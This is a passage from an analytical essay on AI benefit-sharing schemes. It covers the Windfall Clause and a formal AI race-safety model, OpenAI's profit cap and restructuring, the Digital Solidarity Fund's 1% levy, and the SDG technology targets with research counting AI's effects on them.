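Both posts consider a promise of shares instead of cash, which O'Keefe and colleagues had also suggested. English judges are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. A distributor that owned part of the firm would also gain automatically as the firm grew. Promising shares would require a suitable company constitution or the consent of existing shareholders, who would be giving up part of their stake.

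### Would anyone sign?

A company might refuse to sign the Clause, and investors might prefer a rival that had refused. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a firm with a windfall would probably not get to keep all of it. If the public would otherwise demand a heavy tax or nationalisation, the Clause may cost the firm little extra. The firm would also gain goodwill from the day it signed, long before it paid anything. To keep investors, it could pay the distributor in shares and give new investors a prior claim on profits. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a Clause might not be worth pursuing if it would unavoidably distort investment.

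*England & Wales & Windfalls* advises signatories not to publicise the Clause loudly or urge competitors to join, because a regulator might treat that as coordination between rivals. The author considers this unlikely, but a firm that followed the advice would find it harder to gain goodwill, and so would lose much of its reason for signing.

Governments could instead compel payment through taxes, which O'Keefe and colleagues agree are often more legitimate and may be harder to escape. But they argue that a national tax would do little for people in other countries, and they thought a global tax was politically infeasible. They suggest that a well-designed global tax could replace the Clause if one were ever adopted.

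### A race with a shared prize

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Clause mainly to promote fairness and stability. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether it could also make AI development safer, as Bostrom had thought benefit sharing would. Harack later co-wrote the August 2023 proposal for global standards on civilian AI.

They build on a formal version of Bostrom's race that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016:

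1. Each firm has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
2. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. In a disaster, every firm gets nothing.
3. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much firms mind a rival's victory. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as disaster.
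4. If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The Clause adds a pledge by the winner to donate a share *p* of the prize. Firms value donated money at 1 − *d* times as much as prize money, so if *d* is 0.2, a donated dollar is worth 80 cents to them. Because losers also get some value from the donations, the enmity that matters when firms choose a safety level falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *pd*).

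Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a Clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the firms pledge about 65% of the prize and *d* is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader chooses full safety. It gives away most of the prize, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to about 0.87 because the prize is no longer likely to be destroyed.

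Bova and colleagues find that such bargains exist over a wide range of conditions. In their standard case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, firms that don't yet know who is ahead would prefer pledging the entire prize to having no Clause if *d* is at most about 0.4. Firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, for example when more competitors enter, because each has more to lose from carelessness. A leader that learns it is ahead rarely wants to abandon the Clause, although it might want a weaker one.

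The results depend on some generous assumptions. In the model, the Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner then pays. Bova and colleagues show that firms have little reason to leave during the race, but Leike's problem arises afterwards, when the winner already has the safety benefit and only has the payment left to make. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the largest concern is whether firms will honour the pledge.

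The model also requires much larger pledges than those illustrated in the 2020 report. Under the illustrative function, even a firm that earned 10% of world output would give only 18% of its profit. In the example above, an 18% pledge would raise the leader's safety level from 0.40 to 0.47. The Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues sketched it would probably do much more for distribution than for safety.

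### Sharing before the fortune exists

Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Sam Manning, who also worked on the 2025 report by Dennis and colleagues, think a Clause would come too late even if a firm signed it and paid. In *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), they argue for predistribution, or spreading the means of earning income from AI in advance, instead of redistributing the income after a few people have captured it.

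Critics object that a company earning more than 1% of world output would have enough power to overturn or ignore its promise. They also doubt that governments would let a company get that big. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company, which had ruled much of India with its own armies. The two objections conflict, since the first depends on governments being weak and the second on their being strong, but in either case the Clause would have little effect.

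Huang and Manning understate what a firm would pay under the Clause by a factor of ten. They write that a firm with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but it would donate 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits. Their main complaint doesn't depend on the number, because a firm that gives away 18% of its profits still owns the technology and will keep profiting from it. O'Keefe and colleagues had already acknowledged that the Clause shares the profits from advanced AI but not control over it.

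The alternatives in the 2024 essay include wider ownership of AI companies, computing power pooled between countries, and models that work in more languages at release. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, a later essay by Huang and Manning, adds electricity and internet access for poorly connected regions, lower prices for AI in poorer countries, and national funds that hold shares in AI firms. Its main precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Much of this list would be familiar to anyone in ICT4D, but it entered the windfall debate only after 2023.

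The 2020 report discusses a fund that would buy shares in AI companies straight away and give everyone votes and dividends. O'Keefe and colleagues liked that the fund would start early and share control. But companies would resist it more than a windfall pledge, because an obligation that begins now is certain to cost them something, while one that begins when profits reach 1% of world output probably never will. Many could also block the purchase with a "poison pill", a defence against unwanted buyers that often takes effect when a stake reaches 10% to 15%.

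Predistribution gives up the Clause's main attraction, its low cost, to avoid relying on a company's honesty later. Someone has to pay for the power lines and computers now, and Huang and Manning mostly look to governments, development agencies and partnerships with companies for the money. They accept that redistribution may also be needed.

### After 2020

No leading AI company has announced signing a Windfall Clause. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti writes that the proposal "has mostly sat on the shelf since", and suggests starting instead with a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use.

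OpenAI's profit cap, which predated the 2020 report, was the closest thing to a working version of the clause. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment and assigned any further returns to its nonprofit. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. OpenAI also helped to fund the 2020 report, and O'Keefe listed an OpenAI address on it.

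OpenAI's cap on investor returns could start to apply long before the company earned 1% of world output, and the nonprofit would get everything above the cap, instead of the Clause's 20% or 50%. In an extreme windfall, that would have been far more generous than the Clause. But the money would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company, so no independent distributor would have existed to defend the arrangement.

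OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares instead. Taylor (2025) valued them at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and said the foundation would get more if the company's value reached a certain milestone. Microsoft holds 27%, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*.

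The foundation gained wealth it can use now and might never have received under the cap. In return, it gave up its claim to nearly all the profit from an extreme success, the case for which Bostrom and O'Keefe had wanted a promise. In May 2026 it committed an initial $250 million to measuring AI's economic effects, helping people through the transition and finding new ways to share prosperity, according to The American Bazaar. That is about 0.2% of what its shares were worth at the reorganisation.

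The Windfall Trust sketch led to an organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes research on a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a Windfall Clause as one possible source of money. Unlike the 2020 sketch, the fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and work towards a minimum income for everyone. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

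That nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust, has since turned to helping governments prepare for job losses and other economic disruption from AI. In *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, it presents a collection of policies for governments and promises to help with national preparedness plans. *Adrian Brown*, Bloomberg CityLab's profile of the trust's chief executive, describes work with governments and institutions on labour markets, income protection and public finances.

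## The Digital Solidarity Fund, 2003 to 2009

Fifteen years before the Windfall Clause appeared, digital development policy had produced a levy that technology companies paid. The Digital Solidarity Fund opened in Geneva in March 2005. It asked cities and governments to add a clause to their technology contracts requiring the winning supplier to give the fund 1% of the price. The money was for local projects in poor communities. The fund had raised only a few million dollars when it closed in 2009.

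### From telephones to telecentres

The complaint behind the fund was about twenty years old. In the early 1980s the ITU appointed a commission under the British diplomat Donald Maitland to study access to telephones. Its report, *The Missing Link*, came out around the start of 1985. The commission found that nine industrialised countries had three-quarters of the world's 600 million telephones, and that Tokyo had more than all of Africa. It wanted everyone to be within easy reach of a telephone early in the twenty-first century. It also suggested setting aside a small part of the revenue from calls between rich and poor countries for the poorer countries' networks.

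GISWatch's *Innovative financing mechanisms to bridge the digital divide*, part of a civil-society review of internet policy, credits the Maitland report with first identifying the problem. Governments were still setting similar goals in 2015, when the SDGs included a target for universal and affordable internet access.

International calls already brought poorer countries some income, because the operator in the country where a call began paid the operator in the country where it ended. That income shrank as governments opened their telephone markets to competition. *Financing the Information Society in the South* (Accuosto and Johnson 2004) cites a civil-society group's estimate that the new rules cost African operators nearly $2 billion a year.

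In the 1990s, donors began to pay for telecentres, which are public rooms where a village or neighbourhood shares computers, telephones and an internet connection. Richard Heeks, who studies ICT4D at the University of Manchester, explained their popularity in *ICT4D 2.0* (2008), which divides the field's history into three phases:

- From the 1950s to the late 1990s, computers in developing countries mostly did administrative work for governments and large firms.
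- From the late 1990s, donors had both a new tool, the internet, and new targets, the UN's Millennium Development Goals. They wanted quick results, so they copied the telecentre from rural Europe and North America.
- From the late 2000s, projects relied more on mobile phones, which poor people were already buying, and treated them as producers of technology as well as users.

Heeks criticised the telecentre years because many projects did not last, few grew beyond a pilot, and much of the evidence for their benefits was anecdotal. Michael Best and Rajendra Kumar studied failed internet kiosks in rural Tamil Nadu in 2008 and found that many closed because they did not earn enough to cover their costs. Kiosks lasted longer if the owner already had computer training or employed a trained operator. The Digital Solidarity Fund belongs to this middle phase, and its founders worked mainly on finding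 money.

### A dollar per computer

The UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Abdoulaye Wade, the president of Senegal, proposed "digital solidarity" at a preparatory meeting for the summit in February 2003. He wanted richer countries to transfer resources for information technology to poorer ones. He had earlier called the usual model of development aid obsolete.

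Accuosto and Johnson describe the version of the fund that Senegal took to the summit. People would voluntarily donate a dollar when they bought a computer, software or network equipment, and a cent when they used international communications. A foundation would manage the money and publish its accounts online. Its council would have 15 members, one each from government, business and civil society for every region of the world.

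People bought more than 150 million personal computers worldwide in 2003, so a one-dollar contribution on computers alone would have raised over $150 million a year if every buyer had paid. But the contribution was voluntary, and Senegal could not require shops in Europe or America to ask for it.

African governments and most other developing countries, including Brazil, India and China, supported the plan. The United States, the European Union and Japan opposed it. According to Isis International, a women's rights organisation, Japan and the EU resisted every reference to the fund in the summit documents. The EU gave way the day before the summit opened, and by then the fund had been labelled "voluntary".

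### Why donors held back

The rich countries argued that existing sources of finance were enough if governments used them properly. They pointed to the Monterrey Consensus, a 2002 UN agreement on financing development. Jaura (2003), in *Digital Fund to be Considered Later*, reported that donors were also reluctant to set up yet another global fund while they were tightening their budgets.

This argument would have been more convincing if donors had been meeting their existing commitments. The UN's aid target for rich countries was 0.7% of national product, but Jaura put the average at less than 0.3%.

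The American government also objected on different grounds, because it thought poor countries should open their telecommunications markets and attract private investment. It was preparing to test this approach through the Digital Freedom Initiative, starting in Senegal. Accuosto and Johnson doubt the motives behind the programme, because its stated aims included creating jobs in the United States and a business climate that suited American investors.

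Business groups agreed with the American position. They said a fund could not replace private investment and objected to tying one to a single organisation such as the ITU. Companies including Microsoft, Cisco and Hewlett-Packard announced their own partnerships at the summit, worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Accuosto and Johnson write that most of this was equipment and software for education centres, which would also create loyal customers. An African free-software group complained that such deals hurt local programmers.

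The dispute nearly ended the summit. Wade hinted that developing countries might walk out, as they had at trade talks in Cancún that September. In the compromise text, delegates recognised only that some governments wanted a fund and others wanted to study whether one would work. They asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to appoint a task force on the question.

### Cities go first

On 12 December 2003, the last day of the Geneva summit, Wade and the leaders of Geneva, Lyon and the province of Turin created the fund themselves without waiting for the task force. ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund* lists the first contributions as $395,000 from Geneva, €368,000 from Lyon and $500,000 from Senegal, a total of about €1 million. *Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)* (Kapya and Jaston, 2017) traces the cities' involvement to a meeting of local authorities in Lyon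 a week earlier, which had immediately adopted Wade's idea.

The fund was a private foundation under Swiss law, so governments that disliked it could not block it, but they also had no duty to pay for it.

The fund opened formally on 14 March 2005. *Digital Solidarity Report* (Nnenna, 2005) lists 18 founding members: ten cities or regions, seven countries and the organisation of French-speaking states. Kapya and Jaston count 21 members at the launch, including ten states. The countries on the 2005 list were Algeria, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, France, Morocco, Nigeria and Senegal, and France was the only rich one. Even the host government had not decided whether to contribute, according to Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity*.

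The fund's vice president, Amadou Top, told civil-society groups that week that the UN task force had validated the fund by finding existing finance inadequate. He said this had encouraged the EU and the United States to drop their reservations. In APCNews's more modest account, the task force welcomed the voluntary fund, particularly for drawing on the strengths of cities and local authorities.

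Governments agreed on a text that did not oblige them to contribute to the fund. ALAI's *Report from Geneva WSIS 2 Prepcom* (2005) describes a compromise between Ghana and the EU under which states would "welcome" a fund that local governments had set up. This became paragraph 28 of WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which calls the fund an innovative mechanism "of a voluntary nature". An earlier ITU drafting text had offered "welcome/support", but the final text kept only "welcome".

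### One contract under the 1% rule

The founders replaced Senegal's dollar-per-computer proposal with the "Geneva Principle". A public authority that adopted the principle put a digital solidarity clause in every call for bids on technology. The clause required the winning bidder to pay 1% of the contract's value to the fund out of its profit margin. Geneva began applying the principle on 1 January 2005.

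Suppose a city buys €2 million of network equipment from a supplier whose costs are €1.8 million.

1. The city pays the agreed price of €2 million.
2. The supplier owes the fund 1% of that price, which is €20,000.
3. Its profit falls from €200,000 to €180,000, so a levy of 1% on the sale takes 10% of the profit.

If the supplier's margin were only 4%, or €80,000, the same €20,000 would be a quarter of its profit. The 1% bracket in the Windfall Clause would take a much smaller share, because it applies only to profit above a very high threshold.

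However, the supplier may not bear the cost. Every bidder knows about the clause in advance and can add the levy to its price. A bid of about €2,020,200 would leave the supplier with €2 million after paying the fund, so the city's taxpayers would cover the levy. How much of the levy suppliers can pass on depends on how hard they are competing.

The rule was well designed in other ways. It did not depend on a profit forecast, and the amount was easy to check. A supplier that refused to pay would be breaking a contract with its customer. UN News' *Fund for community computer projects launched in Geneva* reports that donors could use a "Digital Solidarity" label, which gave them a little publicity. The main weakness was that the public authority could decline to adopt the clause or drop it later.

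### What the fund raised

Most of the early money came from gifts rather than the 1% rule. At the launch and in the months after, Nigeria promised €500,000, Algeria $500,000 and Ghana €280,000. France, Morocco, Equatorial Guinea, Kenya, the organisation of French-speaking states and five European cities and regions promised €300,000 each. With the €1 million from 2003, the promises totalled a little over €5 million. African governments made nearly half of them, although Wade had designed the fund to move resources from rich countries to poor ones.

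Accounts of the final total differ. GISWatch reports that the fund raised $6.4 million in its lifetime. Daniel Pimienta, a member of its board, wrote in April 2009 that contributors had put in about €6 million, then close to $8 million. If Pimienta was right and donors kept their early promises, later gifts and the 1% rule together brought in at most about €1 million. In that case, the rule can't have covered much more than €100 million of contracts in over four years. If the lower figure is right, some donors probably paid less than they had promised.

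Either total was tiny compared with the need. In 2003 the ITU estimated that it would cost $6.3 billion to give telephone and internet access to 1.5 million unconnected villages, or about $4,200 each. At that price, $6.4 million would have connected around 1,500 villages, one in a thousand, if the fund had spent all of it on connections. If the civil-society estimate was correct, African operators were losing about the same amount every 28 hours because of the new rules on international calls.

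The older channels that donors preferred were not doing much better. According to Accuosto and Johnson, a UNDP trust fund for the same purpose had received just over $7 million by 2004.

### How it closed

At the launch, the head of the ITU, Yoshio Utsumi, urged the fund's managers not to let bureaucracy slow them down. By late 2008 Wade and the fund's new president were openly criticising the secretariat. They did not believe the 1% rule could work, and they wanted to move the fund to Africa and have it run projects directly. Wade told the newspaper *Libération* that France was the only EU state to have contributed and that almost no companies had responded. By then the fund had put about €900,000 into some twenty projects, roughly 15% of the €6 million that Pimienta reports.

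Members failed to agree at a stormy assembly in Lyon that November. A second assembly, in Bamako in January 2009, ordered an independent audit and made Wade responsible for arranging it. In April Pimienta warned a mailing list of civil-society groups that the audit had apparently not started and that the fund had only enough cash to reach its next assembly. He hoped a UN body would take over the fund.

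Charles Geiger, who worked at the UN's trade and development agency, replied in *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (2009) that it had been a mistake to create a private foundation in Geneva that paid Swiss salaries. He wrote that the secretariat had spent a lot on administration and on publicising the 1% rule, without much success. The fund closed later that year.

The fund's troubles suggest that donors were partly right to doubt that another global fund could be run well. But its overheads also looked worse because rich countries refused to join, since offices and salaries cost much the same whether a fund collects €6 million or €60 million.

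### Why equipment went unused

More money would not have been enough. Accuosto and Johnson wrote in 2004 that advanced equipment is useless unless people have the literacy, education and training to operate it and use the information they find. The Tunis Agenda acknowledges much of this, describing funding for training as inadequate and saying that a focus on infrastructure had often led people to overlook content and applications. It also lists maintenance among the problems that had received too little attention.

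Upkeep is hard to fund because donors like one-off projects and rarely cover running costs, as a participant posting as mgurst (2009) observed in the 2009 exchange about the fund. The remark was about civil-society networks, but it applies equally to telecentres. A donor can buy ten computers for a village once, but somebody has to pay for electricity, repairs and an operator every month. If residents see little worth paying for, the village lacks the absorptive capacity to sustain the centre, which shuts when the grant ends, as many of the Tamil Nadu kiosks did.

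The fund's rules reflected some of this experience, reserving its money for community projects and excluding major infrastructure. The Recycler's *HP on project to tackle electronic waste in Africa* (2009) describes a pilot project that the fund also supported, with Hewlett-Packard and a Swiss laboratory, on how South Africa, Morocco and Kenya dealt with discarded electronics. The fund had too few projects and closed too soon to show whether they would have lasted longer than other donors' telecentres.

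### Was the rule ever tried?

Many people in the field concluded that voluntary levies raise little, but defenders of the 1% rule can answer that hardly anyone applied it. By October 2005 the ITU could name only Geneva, which was using it, and the small Swiss town of Delémont, which had promised to. The US federal government was then budgeting about $65 billion a year for information technology. One percent of half that budget would have given the fund $325 million a year, around fifty times what GISWatch reports the fund raised in its lifetime.

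This is a good defence of the rule as a way of collecting money, but a weaker one of leaving adoption voluntary. The organisers spent four years asking public authorities to adopt the clause, and very few did. An authority that agreed risked paying slightly more for its computers, and most of the benefit went to people who could not vote for its leaders.

Compulsory levies have raised more money. Many countries charge telephone companies a small share of their revenue and put it into a universal service fund, which subsidises networks in unprofitable areas. The United States set one up under a 1996 law. However, according to GISWatch, only about 42% of the ITU's member states reported having such a fund in 2021, and many of the funds had left money unspent or spent it on services that few people used.

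## The Sustainable Development Goals and AI for Good, 2015 to 2022

Six years after the Digital Solidarity Fund closed, governments wrote many of its aims into the Sustainable Development Goals. According to allAfrica's *Shared Blueprint for Peace* (2026), all 193 UN member states adopted the goals in 2015. They included the rich countries that had argued over whether to "support" or merely "welcome" a voluntary fund. States had now promised one another access to technology, but the promise was political and had no legal force. None of the technology targets set how much any state owed.

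### What the technology targets promise

Four of the 169 targets deal most directly with access to technology:

- **Target 9.c** is to increase access to information and communications technology significantly, and to "strive" for universal and affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020. These are the countries, a little under 50 of them, that the UN lists as the poorest and most vulnerable.
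- **Target 17.6** is to cooperate more on science, technology and innovation, widen access to them, and share knowledge "on mutually agreed terms".
- **Target 17.7** is to promote the transfer of environmentally sound technologies to developing countries on favourable terms, including below-market ones, again "as mutually agreed".
- **Target 17.8** is to get a technology bank for the least developed countries fully running by 2017, and to make more use of enabling technologies there.

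Because the terms must be "mutually agreed", a company that owns a patent, or a government that controls an export, can decline any terms it dislikes without breaking the promise. Target 17.7 has the strongest language about price, but it covers only environmental technology, which would exclude most AI.

National governments also have a lot of freedom in applying the targets. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Amid the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that the UN treats the targets as aspirational and that each government sets its own to suit its circumstances.

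Target 9.c is the easiest to check, but the result depends on the measure. The UN tracks it by the share of people who live within range of a mobile network. *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (United Nations, 2026) reports that all but 12% of people in the least developed countries have a mobile broadband signal. Yet only 34% of people there were online in 2025, five years after the deadline, compared with 74% worldwide. Most people who are still offline have a signal and are more likely to lack an affordable data plan, a suitable phone, or the skills to use one.

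### A mechanism and a bank

In 2015, governments created the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, one of two bodies meant to help carry out the targets. At the UN's Rio conference in 2012, developing countries had pressed for a way to obtain technology. The mechanism consists of a task team drawn from UN agencies, an annual forum on science and technology, and an online platform that lists technologies and projects. Ten outside experts advise the task team. The mechanism can introduce a ministry to a supplier, but it has no fund to buy or license the supplier's products.

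The UN Technology Bank, which the General Assembly founded in December 2016, helps the least developed countries identify the technologies they need, strengthen their scientific institutions, and get access to research journals. It does not lend money. It opened in Gebze, near Istanbul, in June 2018, and UN officials celebrated the opening as the first SDG target to be met.

The bank depends on voluntary contributions. Turkey, its host, promised $2 million a year for five years. The total is somewhat more than the Digital Solidarity Fund raised in its lifetime, but divided among the 47 countries on the list in 2018, it came to about $43,000 per country per year.

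The bank did at least target a real shortage of researchers. The United Nations counts 88 researchers per million people in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 4,358 in Europe and Northern America. A country with so few researchers will struggle to adapt a foreign technology, whatever it costs. The bank avoided the telecentre donors' main mistake by working on needs and institutions before equipment, but its budget was too small to make much difference.

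### AI for Good

AI entered this system mainly through the ITU, which had also organised the World Summit on the Information Society. In June 2017 the ITU held the first AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, together with other UN agencies and the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. Speakers discussed how AI might help achieve the SDGs and what could go wrong. At the summit, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, proposed a "CERN for AI", an international public laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva.

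In 2018 the AI for Good organisers asked for practical projects, and teams suggested uses such as tracking livestock and predicting deforestation from satellite images. That July the ITU and the World Health Organization set up a group to develop standard tests for medical AI. Since 2020 AI for Good has run online events throughout the year.

The summits did not commit anyone to pay for anything. They also began with a technology and looked for problems it might solve, as many telecentre projects had done. The work on tests for medical AI was probably more useful to poorer countries than most of the demonstrations, because a health ministry without AI specialists could use a shared test to judge a product that a foreign company wanted to sell it.

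Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published a Strategy on New Technologies in September 2018. It was mostly for the UN's own staff, who were to learn about new technologies, host debates on them, and help governments build the capacity to use them. Its stated purpose was to speed up progress on the SDGs while keeping to the UN Charter and human rights law.

Guterres's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation followed in June 2020. It drew on the work of a panel led by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Guterres wanted everyone to have internet access by 2030. He also backed "digital public goods", a category that includes open-source software, open data and open AI models. An open model costs nothing to download, so users don't have to negotiate mutually agreed terms, but someone still has to provide the computers that run it.

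The Roadmap's main criticism about AI was that developing countries were largely missing from forums on its governance. Guterres proposed an advisory body to help correct this and appointed one in October 2023, but he did not ask AI companies to share their profits.

### A windfall spent on the goals

Proponents of windfall pledges, by contrast, had a plan for collecting the money but no settled view of what to spend it on. O'Keefe and colleagues saw the SDGs as one possible answer. They named the AI for Good Fund, the last of the three distributors they sketched in 2020, after existing proposals to use AI for humanitarian causes. Their notes cite the ITU's summit and Guterres's 2018 strategy.

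The money would move in three steps:

1. A firm that owes a payment under the Windfall Clause sends it automatically to an Oversight Body.
2. The Oversight Body divides the money among "pods", each responsible for a field such as health sciences, environmental sciences or infrastructure. It monitors their results, and can create, merge, split or close them.
3. Each pod spends its share on using AI to advance the SDGs. It can hire AI researchers and other experts, create training data, and buy computing power or access to existing systems.

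Each pod covers a field instead of a single goal because the goals overlap. Ending poverty, ending hunger and improving health are separate SDGs, but the problems and their solutions are related, so a pod for each would duplicate the others' work.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dividing the Oversight Body's board between national governments, development experts, democratically elected representatives and AI firms, which would be included because they know what AI can do. The board could release money only to pods, and an outside party could have the right to sue if the board interfered improperly with the pods. The pods would be spread across several politically stable countries so that no single government could take control of them all.

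The fund's main protection, however, would be its choice of goals. A fund that might receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year would tempt governments to seize it or steer it towards their own projects. O'Keefe and colleagues reasoned that it would be safer if it pursued aims that states had already agreed on. They list using existing agreements, holding elections and giving individuals a right to sue as ways to make any windfall distributor legitimate.

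This relies on the SDGs for more than states agreed on. States could all adopt the goals partly because the goals left so much open, including who would pay and which targets came first. A board with $488 billion to spend would have to choose between malaria drugs and railways, and the governments that signed in 2015 never settled that question.

The SDGs also expire in 2030, whereas in O'Keefe and colleagues' worked example a firm earns its windfall in 2060. They expected the fund to move on to other areas of global agreement, such as human rights and environmental treaties, as states achieved the goals. They did not discuss what the fund should do if the goals expired unmet, which now looks much more likely.

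Pods would also have to use AI or address its effects. A pod for people who had lost their jobs to automation could pay them to study or help in their communities, but most pods would look for uses of AI. Some of the best ways to help poor people, such as malaria prevention, involve no AI, and the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be free to pay for them.

The AI requirement suits the firm, which could point to the pods as proof that its technology benefits everyone and might also sell to them. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it would look bad if charitable money flowed back to the donor, so they suggested letting the firm donate its services and deduct them from what it owed, but only when a pod asked for them. They didn't explain how to price these services. Running an AI system can cost much less than its owner charges, so a firm that deducted the list price could pay off a large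 debt cheaply.

One idea in the sketch would be familiar to an ICT4D researcher. Pods could spend money on "building national and local capacity to implement identified solutions", which is close to what development researchers mean by absorptive capacity, but this is one item in a long list of permitted expenses. The fund would mostly use AI on behalf of poorer countries, and its researchers could all work outside them. Targets 17.6 to 17.8, by contrast, aim to help those countries acquire technology and knowledge themselves.

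Katya Klinova, whom O'Keefe and colleagues thank for comments on their report, was at the United Nations when she co-wrote the 2025 report on benefit sharing. In that report, Dennis and colleagues recommend something similar to this sketch that needs no windfall: paying for basic digital infrastructure and for AI applications that serve the SDGs. They consider this promising and low-risk, and they think interested donors could start immediately.

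### Counting what AI could do

Ten academics tried to determine whether AI could advance each SDG target. The best known outside their own fields was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the Asilomar principles. Seven of the ten worked in Sweden, and none listed an institution in a developing country.

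Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each of the 169 targets. They used a method called expert elicitation, which means collecting specialists' judgements in a structured way. In this case they were the specialists:

1. They assigned each goal to one or more members of the group, who searched the literature on its targets.
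2. A member who had taken no part in that search then reviewed the results and challenged the reasoning.
3. They discussed each goal until they agreed.

The researchers needed only one published study to link AI to a target, though they found several for nearly every target. They accepted research on real applications, laboratory studies, reports from bodies such as the UN, and products already on the market, but excluded media reports and educated guesses.

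"The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Achieving the Sustainable Development Goals" concluded that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets and hinder 59. Those numbers add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. Target 1.1, on ending extreme poverty, is on both. AI can find poor areas in satellite images, which helps governments and donors direct aid, but it may also raise the qualifications that jobs require and so leave poor people further behind.

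Because a single weak study could establish a link, Vinuesa and colleagues also graded the evidence. A study with strong data and methods that applied beyond its own setting scored 1, one with data that was harder to generalise 0.75, an anecdotal study 0.5, and a theoretical or speculative one 0.25. For each target, only the strongest study showing benefit and the strongest showing harm counted. A target with one study of benefit graded 0.75 and two studies of harm graded 1 and 0.25 scored 0.75 for benefit and 1 for harm.

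| Group of goals | Targets | AI could help | Weighted by evidence | AI could hinder | Weighted by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 77% | 31 (38%) | 25% |
| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 55% | 20 (33%) | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 85% | 8 (30%) | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 71% | 59 (35%) | 23% |

Weighting reduced the share for harm by about a third and the share for benefit by only a tenth. Vinuesa and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the harms are less real. Researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news about AI, harms may take years to appear, and few established methods exist for measuring them.

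### What the counts leave out

The figure of 134 counts the targets for which at least one published study suggests AI could help. People often repeat it as a measure of how much AI will do for development, but a target that AI might transform counts the same as one it might help slightly. Many of the studies also took place in laboratories, with small datasets or prototypes, and Vinuesa and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict real-world effects from them.

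The weighting also has a flaw. It counts only the strongest study for each target so that targets with many studies don't have an advantage. But the more studies a target has, the more likely one of them is strong, so popular research topics probably still score higher.

They defined AI very broadly, as any software that can do at least one of several things, such as perceive, predict, make decisions or hold a conversation. Some of their examples are hard to fit even within that definition. To illustrate how AI could undermine the clean energy goal, they cited the electricity used by Bitcoin, which is a cryptocurrency and not a form of AI.

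The most important limitation for benefit sharing is that Vinuesa and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which anyone had applied AI to the SDGs in countries without strong AI research. Systems that automate harvesting, for instance, were mostly in wealthy countries. Small farmers who can't afford such equipment could fall further behind large producers, which would work against the goal of ending hunger. Vinuesa and colleagues therefore ask funders to support systems designed around local problems and cultures instead of transferring finished ones from rich countries, a recommendation that Heeks and other critics of the telecentres would have agreed with.

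A later systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, linked 44.4% of the uses it found to the goal on industry, innovation and infrastructure and 27.2% to the goal on health. It found none with a direct effect on the goals for poverty, clean water or energy, although Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target under those three goals. The two results don't contradict each other, because the review counted only direct effects, but apparently few people were yet using AI to reduce poverty.

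### Tegmark's side of the paper

Like writers in the windfall tradition, Vinuesa and colleagues warn that AI could create great wealth that goes mainly to people who are already well off. As an example, they compare the three largest carmakers in Detroit in 1990 with Google, Apple and Facebook in 2014. The technology companies had almost the same revenue as the carmakers, but a ninth as many employees and 30 times the stock market value. A larger share of the income therefore went to owners rather than workers.

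They also argue that AI safety research becomes more important as societies rely more on AI, and mention systems, such as autonomous weapons, that could be catastrophic if they escaped control. In a statement from KTH (2020), the Stockholm university where Vinuesa worked, Tegmark said policymakers need to understand AI before they regulate it, since uninformed policy could be counterproductive.

But the remedies Vinuesa and colleagues propose are laws, ethical standards and better-directed research. They do not propose that AI companies pay poorer countries, and they do not discuss who should own the most capable systems. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) later supported an 18th SDG on digital technologies, which would also be a commitment among states, together with rules for specific uses of AI.

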